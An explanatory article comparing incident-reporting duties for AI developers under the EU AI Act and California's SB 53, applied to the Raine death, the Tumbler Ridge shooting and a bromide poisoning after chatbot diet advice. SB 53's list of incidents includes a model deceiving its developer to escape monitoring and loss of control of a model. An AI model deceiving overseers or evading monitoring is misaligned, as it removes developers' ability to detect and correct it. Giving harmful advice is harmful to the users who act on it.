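| AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally due on 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay for high-risk rules | Serious incidents, once a link to the system is established or reasonably likely | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death |
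| SB 53, developers of the largest models | In force since 1 January 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. A general chatbot usually falls under the Act's rule for general-purpose models, because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details of that rule. Companies that sign it agree to report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved, if they have established a causal link or consider one reasonably likely. They also agree to look for incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports.

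A company in the EU has to report a harm if it considers a causal link to its system reasonably likely, even without proof. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. A provider that took the same view of a similar death in Europe could conclude that it had nothing to report, and an outsider without the logs would struggle to challenge that judgement.

SB 53 sets a much higher bar. Its four categories are:

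- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and injured about 25. Even if a court found that ChatGPT had helped her, the shooting would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

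The bromide poisoning would fall even further short in California, but in Europe a similar case could qualify as serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines, however, run from when the company learns of the harm. The doctors' report came out on 5 August 2025, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. If OpenAI first heard of the case then, a 15-day reporting period would have started only after the man had fallen ill, spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.
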